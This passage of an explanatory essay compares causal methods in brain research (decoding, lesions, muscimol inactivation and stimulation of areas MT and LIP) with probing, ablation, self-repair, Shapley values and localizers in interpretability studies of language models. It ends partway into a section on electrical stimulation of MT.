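The two sets of labels describe the same board, but "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe uses the same weights on every turn, so it can't account for that switch. Colour seems the natural way to describe a disc to human players, and Nanda and colleagues warn about projecting such preconceptions onto a model.

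The new probes also allowed a simpler intervention. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations in each layer made the model move as if an opponent's disc were the player's own, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction made it move as if a disc were gone, with 0.02 errors. These results make it very likely that the model used the directions the probes had found.

From about the middle of a game, the model sometimes had the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may not always have worked out the board first. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that it had more than one way of finding legal moves.

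Later work found models in which the board could be read out but had little effect on the moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that first-layer probes did about equally well on Othello models with one, four and eight layers. Editing the board along the probed directions changed the moves of the four-layer model but not those of the one-layer model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also reports a weak link between the probed board and the next move. The probe often recovered the correct board when the model's move was illegal.

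### Decoding brain scans

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, each containing many neurons. Researchers train a classifier on the pattern across these blocks to predict, for example, whether a volunteer is looking at a face or a house. This procedure, called decoding, is much the same as probing.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named the assumption behind many such studies the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false. The experimenter builds the classifier, and other parts of the brain may be unable to use the pattern it relies on. A classifier can also succeed when the experimenter is wrong about how the information is represented. *Inferential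 Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded numbers stored in binary by using features of their decimal form, which worked because each binary number corresponds to exactly one decimal number. Similarly, the nonlinear Othello probe read black and white from a model that seems to have used "mine" and "yours".

Defenders of decoding can reply that one brain area can only take information from another if the information is there, and that decoding is a good way to find out where it is. That seems right, but it defends a weaker claim than the dictum, since a pattern can contain information without representing it. Ritchie and colleagues do not reject decoding, and suggest ways to improve the dictum so that decoding results can better support claims about representation. Brain researchers cannot take the next step in the Othello studies, because they cannot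 rewrite one detail of a pattern in a volunteer's visual cortex and see whether the volunteer acts on it.

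## Lesions and inactivation in brains

Researchers can test whether an animal's brain uses an area for a task by disabling that area and seeing whether the animal can still do the task. A lesion permanently destroys the tissue, while inactivation temporarily silences it, often with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons near the injection site from firing for a few hours.

### From impairment to function

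A monkey can do worse at a task after losing a brain area even if that area plays no part in the task. Long nerve fibres run through many parts of the brain on their way elsewhere, and a surgeon who cuts out an area also cuts the fibres passing through it. The monkey may then fail because two other areas have lost their connection.

Ibotenic acid kills nerve cells but largely spares the fibres passing through the area, which surgery can cut. Course notes from Brown University describe an early study in monkeys in which fewer than 5% of the neurons at the injection site survived, while the fibres of the surrounding white matter were unharmed. The monkeys had trouble following a moving target with their eyes but recovered within a week. In older studies, surgical removal caused permanent deficits and also disturbed eye movements to stationary targets. Cut fibres probably explain some of that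 difference, although surgeons may also have removed more tissue.

Sparing the fibres doesn't protect distant areas. An undamaged area that suddenly loses its usual input may stop working properly, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. The animal may also be impaired more generally. A monkey that is drowsy, or no longer thirsty enough to work for juice, will do badly at almost anything. To rule this out, experimenters need a second task that the monkey can still do.

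Recovery makes lesion results harder to interpret. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that if performance returns after a permanent lesion, either the area was never directly involved or another area has taken over its function.

An experiment that avoids all these problems shows that the area is necessary for the task under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show what the area contributes.

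### Lesions of area MT

The middle temporal area (MT) is a region of a monkey's visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons respond more strongly to movement in one direction than in the opposite one. Newsome and Paré (*A selective impairment of motion perception following lesions*, 1988) tested whether monkeys need MT to judge motion. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, 1990) later described the results alongside recordings from MT.

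Each monkey watched a patch of moving dots while keeping its eyes on a central point. Some of the dots moved together, either up or down, and the rest moved at random. The monkey then reported the shared direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right. Its threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to answer correctly 82% of the time.

MT contains a map of the opposite half of the visual field. The experimenters injected ibotenic acid at the point on this map that matched the dots' position, usually destroying only 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, one monkey's thresholds were three to eight times higher than before. Its thresholds were normal for dots in the other half of its visual field, so drowsiness or lack of thirst could not explain the deficit. The monkey could also still judge the orientation of faint, stationary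 stripes in the affected half, so it was not simply seeing less there. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

With daily practice, the monkey's thresholds returned to normal within a week. In another monkey, the team destroyed all of MT in one hemisphere. That monkey's thresholds stayed high permanently, though not as high as in the first week. Pathways outside MT evidently compensated for some of the loss, but not all of it.

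Newsome and colleagues considered another explanation for the lesion results. MT might only supply a steady, nonspecific input that keeps another area working, and that area might carry the direction signals. The spared tasks do not rule this out, because the other area could also be specialised for motion and have its own map of the visual field. The team therefore recorded from MT neurons while monkeys did the task. An observer judging direction from the firing of one example neuron would have had a threshold of 4.4%, slightly better than the monkey's 6.1%. MT's direction signals were therefore good enough for the task, and electrically stimulating its neurons changed the monkeys' judgements.

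### Double dissociation

The MT lesions impaired one task, judging motion, and spared another, judging stripes. This pattern, called a single dissociation, could arise even if both tasks depend on the same processing. If the motion task needs more of that processing, mild damage would affect that task first.

In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber called for stronger evidence, which he named a double dissociation. Damage in one place impairs the first task but not the second, and damage in another place impairs the second but not the first. To see what this rules out, suppose that both tasks depend on a single resource, that a patient has an amount *r* of it left, and that scores on both tasks rise with *r*. If patient P does better than patient Q on the first task, P must have more of the resource:

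r_P > r_Q

P then cannot do worse than Q on the second task. If P does worse, the two tasks depend on at least partly different things, provided the patients were similar before their injuries and go about the tasks in the same way.

Vision research has an example. First-order motion is the movement of lighter and darker regions. In second-order motion, something else moves, such as a region of higher contrast that is no brighter on average than its surroundings. Vaina and Cowey (1996), in *Impairment of the perception of second order motion*, describe a patient with a small lesion next to the human equivalent of MT. In one half of his visual field, he had trouble seeing several kinds of second-order motion, but his perception of first-order motion was intact. Another patient, with damage centred on visual areas V2 and V3, had trouble with first-order motion but not second-order motion. It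 is therefore very unlikely that one kind of motion is simply harder to see than the other.

A double dissociation does not establish that the brain has a separate module for each kind of motion. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice warned in 1988 that separate modules would produce double dissociations, but so would other arrangements. Primary visual cortex, for example, contains a continuous map of the visual field. Damage at one place on the map leaves a patient unable to see a light in the upper part of the field but able to see one in the lower part, and damage at another place does the reverse. The two abilities are doubly dissociated, even though the map has no boundary between modules and the cortex does much the same work throughout.

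Two tasks can also share most of their processing and differ only in a late step. Vaina and Cowey concluded that separate pathways for motion exist, but left open whether they divide at MT or much earlier. Motion perception depends on more than one area. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* discusses a patient who lost motion vision after damage around MT in both hemispheres, and notes that damage to the posterior parietal cortex can also impair it. *The role of human ventral visual cortex in motion perception* links such deficits to damage in the right ventral visual pathway, which is better known for its role in recognising objects.

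### Inactivating two areas in the same task

Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), like activity in MT, correlates with a monkey's judgements of motion. Many LIP neurons respond when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. If one of the two answer targets is in that place, their firing rate rises while the monkey watches motion that favours that target, and it rises faster when the motion is stronger. A component that added up evidence for a decision would behave this way.

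Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas and then inactivated each in turn. Two monkeys watched a patch of small striped elements for about a second and reported the main direction of movement. The team first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was identical. They used choice probability, which is the chance that a neuron fires more on a random trial ending in one choice than on a random trial ending in the other. Like the AUROC score for probes, it is 0.5 when firing and choice are unrelated.

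For the inactivations, the team injected muscimol and used electrodes at least a millimetre away to check that the neurons had gone silent. They then fitted a curve to the monkey's choices:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Here *P* is the probability of choosing one particular target, and *x* is the strength of the motion, positive if it favours that target and negative if it favours the other. The slope β measures how sensitive the monkey is to motion, and α measures its bias towards one target.

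| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing MT badly impaired the monkeys' performance, and moving the stimulus to an unaffected part of the visual field restored it. Silencing LIP had no clear effect on either sensitivity or bias, although LIP's activity predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT's did. The drug did work in LIP, since monkeys that were free to look at either of two remembered targets chose the one on the affected side 8.9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

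From recordings alone, researchers would have picked the wrong area as the more important one for this task. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision-related activity may come from feedback from other areas or develop through long training.

Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, provide direct evidence that decision-related signals in an area can come from outside it. They used muscimol to silence neurons in MT in two monkeys and in V4, another visual area, in two more. The electrodes still picked up local field potentials, slow voltage changes that partly reflect the input an area receives. In one frequency range, these voltages predicted the monkeys' choices about as well after the injection (0.521) as before it (0.526), even though the local neurons could no longer send signals on. In a higher range, the relationship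 fell from 0.521 to chance. So even MT, which monkeys clearly need for judging motion, has some decision-related activity that plays no part in the decision.

### Temporary inactivation and permanent lesions

Inactivation can also make an area look more important than it is. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared temporary inactivation with permanent lesions of motor cortex in rats that had learned a skilled pattern of movements, and of a forebrain region in zebra finches that had learned their courtship song.

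Temporary inactivation severely disrupted both skills, but after permanent lesions of the same areas, the skills came back without retraining. The inactivation result alone would normally count as good evidence that the animals needed those areas. But if the area inactivated in the birds had held essential instructions for the song, it is hard to see how they could sing normally without it.

In the finches, the inactivated region sends signals to a second area that controls song. When those signals stopped, activity in the second area became abnormal and the song deteriorated. Over the following days, neurons in the second area adjusted their own activity back towards normal, and the song recovered. The initial deterioration therefore came from disturbed activity in the second area. The rat results fit the same account, but the team worked out the mechanism only in the finches.

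Some neuroscientists call this the difference between an instructive and a permissive role. An area with an instructive role supplies information that shapes the behaviour, while one with a permissive role only allows other areas to work normally. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports an argument that recovery from a permanent lesion is a hallmark of a permissive role. By that standard, the monkey's recovery within a week of a small MT lesion would be evidence against an instructive role for MT. But most of that monkey's MT was still intact, and the monkey that lost all of MT in one hemisphere never fully recovered.

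If MT supplied only a steady input, as Newsome and colleagues considered in 1990, its role would be permissive. Katz and colleagues' MT result cannot exclude this possibility on its own, because they tested the monkeys within hours of the injection, when distant effects would be strongest. The lasting deficit after the complete lesion and the direction signals in MT make an instructive role much more likely.

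Effects on distant areas are less of a problem for the LIP result, because they usually add deficits and there was no deficit here. Anyone who believes LIP has a role in these decisions has to explain why silencing it had so little effect.

### Whether LIP plays no part in the decision

Silencing LIP had no statistically significant effect, but the figures imply a rough 95% confidence interval from a 2% gain in sensitivity to a 9% loss. LIP could therefore make a small contribution, but not one as large as MT's, at least for the tissue that the team silenced in this task.

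Researchers dispute how much of LIP Katz and colleagues silenced. Katz and colleagues estimated that each injection silenced a region at least 2.5 mm in radius. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys and found them spread over 6 to 10 mm in one direction and 3 to 7 mm in the other. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Larger injections risk spreading the drug into neighbouring areas.

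Two of the monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before the inactivation. In most sessions, this bias had almost disappeared by the 500th trial. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The inactivated neurons stayed silent throughout, so other parts of the brain, or LIP neurons that were still active, must have compensated.

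Katz and colleagues had looked for an effect that fades like this, which an average over a whole session could hide. They tracked accuracy and bias through each session and found no early change. In 13 sessions they also tested the monkeys while infusing the drug, and again found no change. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections had a weaker effect initially, and that neurons at the edge of the silenced region compensated faster. This is plausible but untested. They also suggest that the conspicuous movement in Katz and colleagues' display may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time, which is what LIP supposedly does.

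The positive result is also weaker evidence about LIP's function than it may seem, because partial neglect of one side would also produce a bias against that side. Katz and colleagues saw a similar bias when their monkeys had a free choice of targets. An effect on sensitivity would be better evidence that LIP weighs motion evidence, but that effect varied from monkey to monkey. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and represents the evidence for both answers, so the main effect should be a bias. Katz and colleagues had tried to reduce help from the other hemisphere by putting both targets on the affected side, and they still found no clear impairment in six sessions.

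LIP may matter more in other tasks. Katz and colleagues placed an answer target, but never the motion, in the silenced part of the visual field, and acknowledged that LIP might contribute differently if the motion were there. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* describes later inactivation experiments by David Freedman's group in which LIP had a causal role in evaluating stimuli that mattered for the task. Together, these results make it unlikely that LIP is indispensable for judging the direction of motion, but it may still normally contribute.

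### Compensation within a second

Compensation can be much faster than the hundreds of trials it took in LIP. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a virus to make MT neurons produce a protein that suppresses their firing under red light. The light reached at most about half a millimetre of tissue, so the team could suppress a small cluster of neurons that preferred the same direction. They could also do this on some trials but not others.

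As expected, the monkeys became less likely to choose that direction. The team measured this bias as the change in motion strength that would have had the same effect. In sessions of at least 800 trials, the bias was 3.5 percentage points during the first 500 trials and 0.7 points afterwards, which was not clearly different from zero. It shrank even though the light suppressed the neurons at least as strongly in the later trials. Even early in a session, the bias was only 0.6 points when the motion lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds, compared with 4.7 points when the motion was brief.

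The monkeys could not have prepared for this, because long and short trials came in random order. Learning from lost rewards is also an unlikely explanation, since the monkeys earned slightly more on trials with the light. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later stages of processing detect the abnormal activity and rely on other neurons instead.

If the team had used only long trials, they would have found almost no effect in an area that other evidence strongly ties to judging motion. The same reasoning weakens the case against LIP but doesn't eliminate it. In Katz and colleagues' experiment, silencing MT caused a severe deficit even though the motion lasted over a second, which suggests that the brain compensates this quickly only when it loses a small group of neurons.

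Researchers can test for compensation by also disabling the possible substitute. Monkeys can start rapid eye movements through either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. *Methods matter* reports that permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Sometimes the substitute is normally inactive. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, in which inhibiting cells that had been active in a particular place caused previously quiet cells to fire.

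Unit C in the three-unit network does the same. When an experimenter silences A, C switches on for the stripe and the output stays correct. Silencing B or C alone also leaves the output correct, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that the network needs none of them. Only silencing A and C together stops the output from responding to the stripe.

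## Ablation in artificial networks

To ablate a component of an artificial network, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the component's activation with another value, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Unlike ablation in a brain, this carries no risk of cutting nerve fibres or of a drug spreading into neighbouring tissue. The weights stay the same, so the network is intact again on the next run. The hard part is choosing the replacement value, because later components take it as input, and any value, including zero, may affect what they do.

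The ablation effect is the average loss with the component replaced minus the average loss with the network intact:

Δ = E[L(f_ablated(x))] − E[L(f(x))]

Here *f* is the intact network, f_ablated is the same network with the replacement in place, and *E* is an average over inputs. The loss *L* rises as the output gets worse. If *L* measures error against the right answers, Δ can be negative, as one would expect for the heads in GPT-2 small that push the output away from the correct name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's output, so even an improvement counts as a change.

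### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers mostly use one of five replacements.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component outputs nothing? | The component may never output zero normally |
| Mean over many inputs | Does the model need this output to vary with the input? | The mean may be a value that no input produces |
| Value from a random other input (resampling) | What if the output belongs to an unrelated input? | It may contradict the rest of the network |
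| Value from a matched input (counterfactual) | Does the model need the detail that differs between the two inputs? | Someone has to construct a suitable match |
| Best constant (optimal ablation) | How well can the rest of the model do without information from this component? | The best constant may bring a backup into play |

Zero is the most common replacement value for an ablated component and probably the worst default. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. If a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. The mean, 5, is much less extreme. Resampling uses a value that the component actually produces, but the combination of that value with the network's other activations may still be new.

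According to Li and Janson, an ablation can do damage by deleting information about the input that later components need, or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. After spoofing, the later components may process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a contradictory mixture of information that no training input produced.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the smallest loss, which they find by gradually adjusting it. A constant carries no information about the current input, so this method deletes as much information as using zero or the mean. It also never does more damage than resampling does on average, because the loss from resampling is an average of the losses from many fixed values, and the best fixed value cannot be worse than that average. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that caused by optimal ablation comes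 from spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John. For the median attention head or other component, the optimal effect was only 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resampling effect and 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect. By their argument, most of the effect researchers measure with the older methods is harm from the inserted value. The choice of method also changes which components look important. Counterfactual ablation ranked components much as optimal ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.907), but agreed less well with zero ablation (0.590).

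The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter this much. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared setting a model's weights, rather than its activations, to zero with setting them to their overall mean. The median difference in how far the model's predictions shifted was about 2%, because the mean weight was close to zero. The choice can matter more for activations. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that some methods for finding important components did well when researchers swapped in activations from other inputs but much worse under zero ablation.

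### Ablating unit A

The three-unit network shows how far the results can differ. In this network, A = x, C = x × (1 − A) and y = A + C, where x is 1 for a stripe and 0 for a blank. Let the loss be (y − x)², which is zero when the network is intact.

| Replacement | y for a blank | y for a stripe | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A set to its mean, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
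| A taken from a random picture | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A taken from the opposite picture | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A set to the best constant, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Setting A to 0 does not change *y*, because C compensates. With A at 0.5, C supplies the other 0.5 for a stripe, so *y* is still 1. For a blank, C stays at 0 and *y* rises to 0.5. Every replacement of A alone leaves the output for a stripe correct. Errors occur only for blanks, where the inserted value falsely signals a stripe and the network cannot correct it. When A and C are both set to 0, *y* is always 0, so the network is right only half the time.

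In the intact network, A is never 0.5. It is often 0, but never when there is a stripe, so even setting A to 0 on an input with a stripe produces a combination that never normally occurs.

Optimal ablation replaces A with the constant that does the least harm. Here that constant lets C take over completely, so the measured effect is zero. This is the correct answer to Li and Janson's question about how well the network can do without A, but it is misleading as a measure of what A does in the intact network, where A alone carries the signal.

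### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found components like C in a real model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's top token, which researchers can calculate from what the layer adds to the residual stream. The total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues measured the total effect by replacing each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation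 should also disrupt later layers.

The later layers compensated for the loss. In one example, the team ablated attention layer 18 and the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They also found that some late MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers and process each token separately, normally lower the score of the top token. After an ablation, these layers lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

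Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, using ordinary text from the models' training data. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

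Rushing and Nanda identified two causes, one of which is normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the other components makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. They studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Normalisation amplified the remaining scores on 91% of these tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation.

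They estimate that normalisation contributes around 30% on average, but describe this figure in some places as a share of the head's direct effect and in others as a share of the self-repair. They also warn that it is only a rough indication.

The other cause is that later components stop counteracting the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this offsetting. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did so on different prompts.

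### Backups and counterweights

Self-repair happens within a single run, so it cannot come from relearning or from the slow readjustment that restored the finches' song. It is not obvious why training would produce it, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout, also shows self-repair, so the effect does not depend on dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails.

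Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there may be nothing to explain of this kind, because the components that seem to respond to the damage were doing the same thing before it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team moved these neurons in steps from their normal value towards their value on the partner statement, and described each step as a dose:

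λ = 2(m − v) / d

Here *v* is the value the researcher sets, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and *d* is its value on the partner minus its value on the original statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the statements, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner.

Any ablation has a dose on this scale, but the researcher usually doesn't choose it. For unit A, *m* is 0.5. When the picture has a stripe, setting A to zero gives a dose *d* of −1, which is a complete reversal. When the picture is blank, setting A to zero gives a dose of 1, which is no intervention.

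Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly linearly with dose, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should start contributing only once the signal is weak enough. The team calls 52 of these 68 directions counterweights, which support the verdict less as the main neurons' signal gets stronger. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction).

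Unit C fits this description too. When there is a stripe, C equals 1 − A, so it offsets any change in A by the same amount in the opposite direction. It is wired this way whether or not anyone ablates A. The ablation result doesn't show that C exists to cover for A's failures, which calling it a backup would suggest. The same caution applies to the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated, so "backup" describes their causal role in one task and may explain little about why training kept them.

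The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues is too narrow to support their further claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They studied one task at one position in the text, and chose directions that the weights link to words such as "true" and "lie". In GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule. Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could cause it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, but shifting a neuron towards its value on a partner statement may not shrink the residual stream the way removing a whole head does.

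### Ablating several components together

Researchers can look for backups like C by removing the components that seem to perform the function and then checking which others become more important. In the models with two main neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that intervening on both changed the later directions more than intervening on either one alone. At low doses, the joint change was larger than the sum of the separate changes.

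Researchers cannot ablate every combination of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible sets. Researchers therefore need some idea of which components might compensate for one another before they start.

They can also test whether a chosen set is sufficient. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, score this as

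F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here *m* is the whole model's performance, m_C is the performance with only the chosen circuit intact, and m_∅ is the performance with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. In the three-unit network, A scores 1 with B and C zeroed, and C scores 1 with A and B zeroed, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

### Shapley values

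Shapley values are a way of dividing credit among components that can replace one another. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players who cooperate. Applied to a network, the procedure starts with every component ablated and restores them one at a time. Each component gets credit for the improvement when it returns. Since this depends on which components are already working, the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

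φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of components that does not include component *i*. Here *n* is the total number of components, |*S*| is the number in *S*, and v(*S*) is the network's performance when only the components in *S* are working. The first bracket is the fraction of possible restoration orders in which exactly the members of *S* are restored before *i*.

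With A and C both zeroed, the loss is 0.5. If A comes back first, the loss falls to 0, so A gets credit for 0.5 and C gets nothing when it returns. In the opposite order, C gets 0.5 and A gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives

φ_A = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25

φ_C = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25

B's value is zero because restoring it never helps. The values add up to 0.5, the whole difference between the ablated and the intact network. Ablating one unit at a time had given all three units an effect of zero, so the Shapley values are better at finding the units that can carry the signal. But they don't show which unit normally carries it, since A and C receive the same credit even though C is never active in the intact network.

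Shapley values also depend on the replacement value. If the researcher replaces each unit's output with its normal mean, which is 0.5 for A and 0 for C, then ablating both makes *y* always 0.5 and the loss 0.25. Restoring A alone brings the loss to 0, but restoring C alone reduces it only to 0.125. A's Shapley value is then 0.1875 and C's is 0.0625, so A gets three times as much credit as C instead of the same amount. For large networks, researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders, because the number of orders grows even faster than the number of sets.

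### Units chosen by a language localizer

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a test called a localizer. They scan the brain while the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the areas that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. They ranked every unit by a t-value, which is the difference between its average responses to the sentences and to the non-words, divided by the uncertainty in that difference.

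They then ablated the top units in ten of the models. Removing the top 0.125% (about 164 of the 131,072 units in a model like Llama-3-8B) lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 when the same number of random units were removed. With the top 1% removed, the models completed "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, but with a random 1% removed, they still gave the usual ending in most of the examples shown.

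This is good evidence that the localizer picks out units that matter more than most, but it is less clear that they matter for language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues had no task that the ablation left intact, comparable to the stationary stripes in Newsome and Paré's experiment on MT. They acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task set in words. Since words are a language model's only input, the model could need these units for everything.

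Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and rounding their values slightly can wreck a model. Hanna and colleagues argue that a search for large differences in activation will tend to find these units, and that setting them to zero would do enormous damage whatever their role. Their objection to zero ablation is sound, but their argument about the search is weaker, because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 doesn't change its t-value. The search could still select these units, so the experiment needs a control group of units with equally large activations, which random selection doesn't provide.

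Hanna and colleagues also looked for a language network by finding circuits in five models for ten tasks. Five tasks involved the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five involved its use, such as naming a country's capital. Each circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. If one network handled the form of language, the circuits for the five form tasks should share many connections. Their median overlap was 0.15, where 1 means identical circuits, compared with 0.11 between a form task and a use task. However, circuits for form tasks did perform other form tasks better than use tasks, so the two groups of circuits may still work differently.

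Localizers for other abilities have given mixed results. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried one for demanding reasoning and one for theory of mind (working out what other people believe). Ablating the selected units had the expected effect in only three models for reasoning and four for theory of mind. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in 16 models with stricter controls in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They compared zeroing the 1% of units the localizer ranked highest with zeroing random units and the least active units. Zeroing the top units did no significant extra damage on any of the tests. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the least active units did more damage than zeroing the top ones. Units from the arithmetic localizer also mattered more for the theory-of-mind tests than units from the theory-of-mind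 localizer.

Later studies are more favorable to localizers. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablated theory-of-mind units in 20 models, again with the least active units as a control, and concluded that the selected units generally contributed to understanding what speakers imply. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used localizers for 67 features of English syntax in seven models and report that the units they found support the models' performance on syntax. These results suggest that localizers can identify units with a causal role, but the failures reported by Jamaa and colleagues show that a strong response in a localizer does not establish that role.

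Even without a spared task, comparing the damage to two languages can test whether an ablation is selective. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ablated Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models and measured the damage to both languages. Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model. In 12 models, ablating the English-selective neurons did not hurt English significantly more than Chinese. Combined, the two comparisons showed greater damage to the targeted language in all 17 models. The study chose the neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the sensitivity of the loss to that activation. With a different measure of importance, however, the asymmetry between Chinese and English reversed.

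## Stimulation, steering and activation patching

Researchers can also test a component by forcing activity into it. In brains, they usually pass a weak electric current through an electrode, which makes the neurons near its tip fire. In artificial networks, they can set a component's activation to any value, including one copied from a run on a different input.

### Electrical stimulation of area MT

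After lesioning and recording from MT, Newsome and colleagues stimulated it electrically. MT neurons are grouped in columns by the direction of motion they prefer, so a weak current can excite a small group with mostly the same preference. The team chose sites where the preferred direction stayed the same along at least 0.15 mm of the electrode's path. They used a 10-microamp current, which in an earlier study had directly excited only neurons within about 0.085 mm of the electrode tip.

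Three monkeys judged whether dots were moving in the direction that the neurons at the site preferred or in the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the team applied the current for as long as the dots were visible. If the monkeys relied on these neurons, the current should act like extra dots moving in the preferred direction, so the team measured its effect as a percentage of dots.

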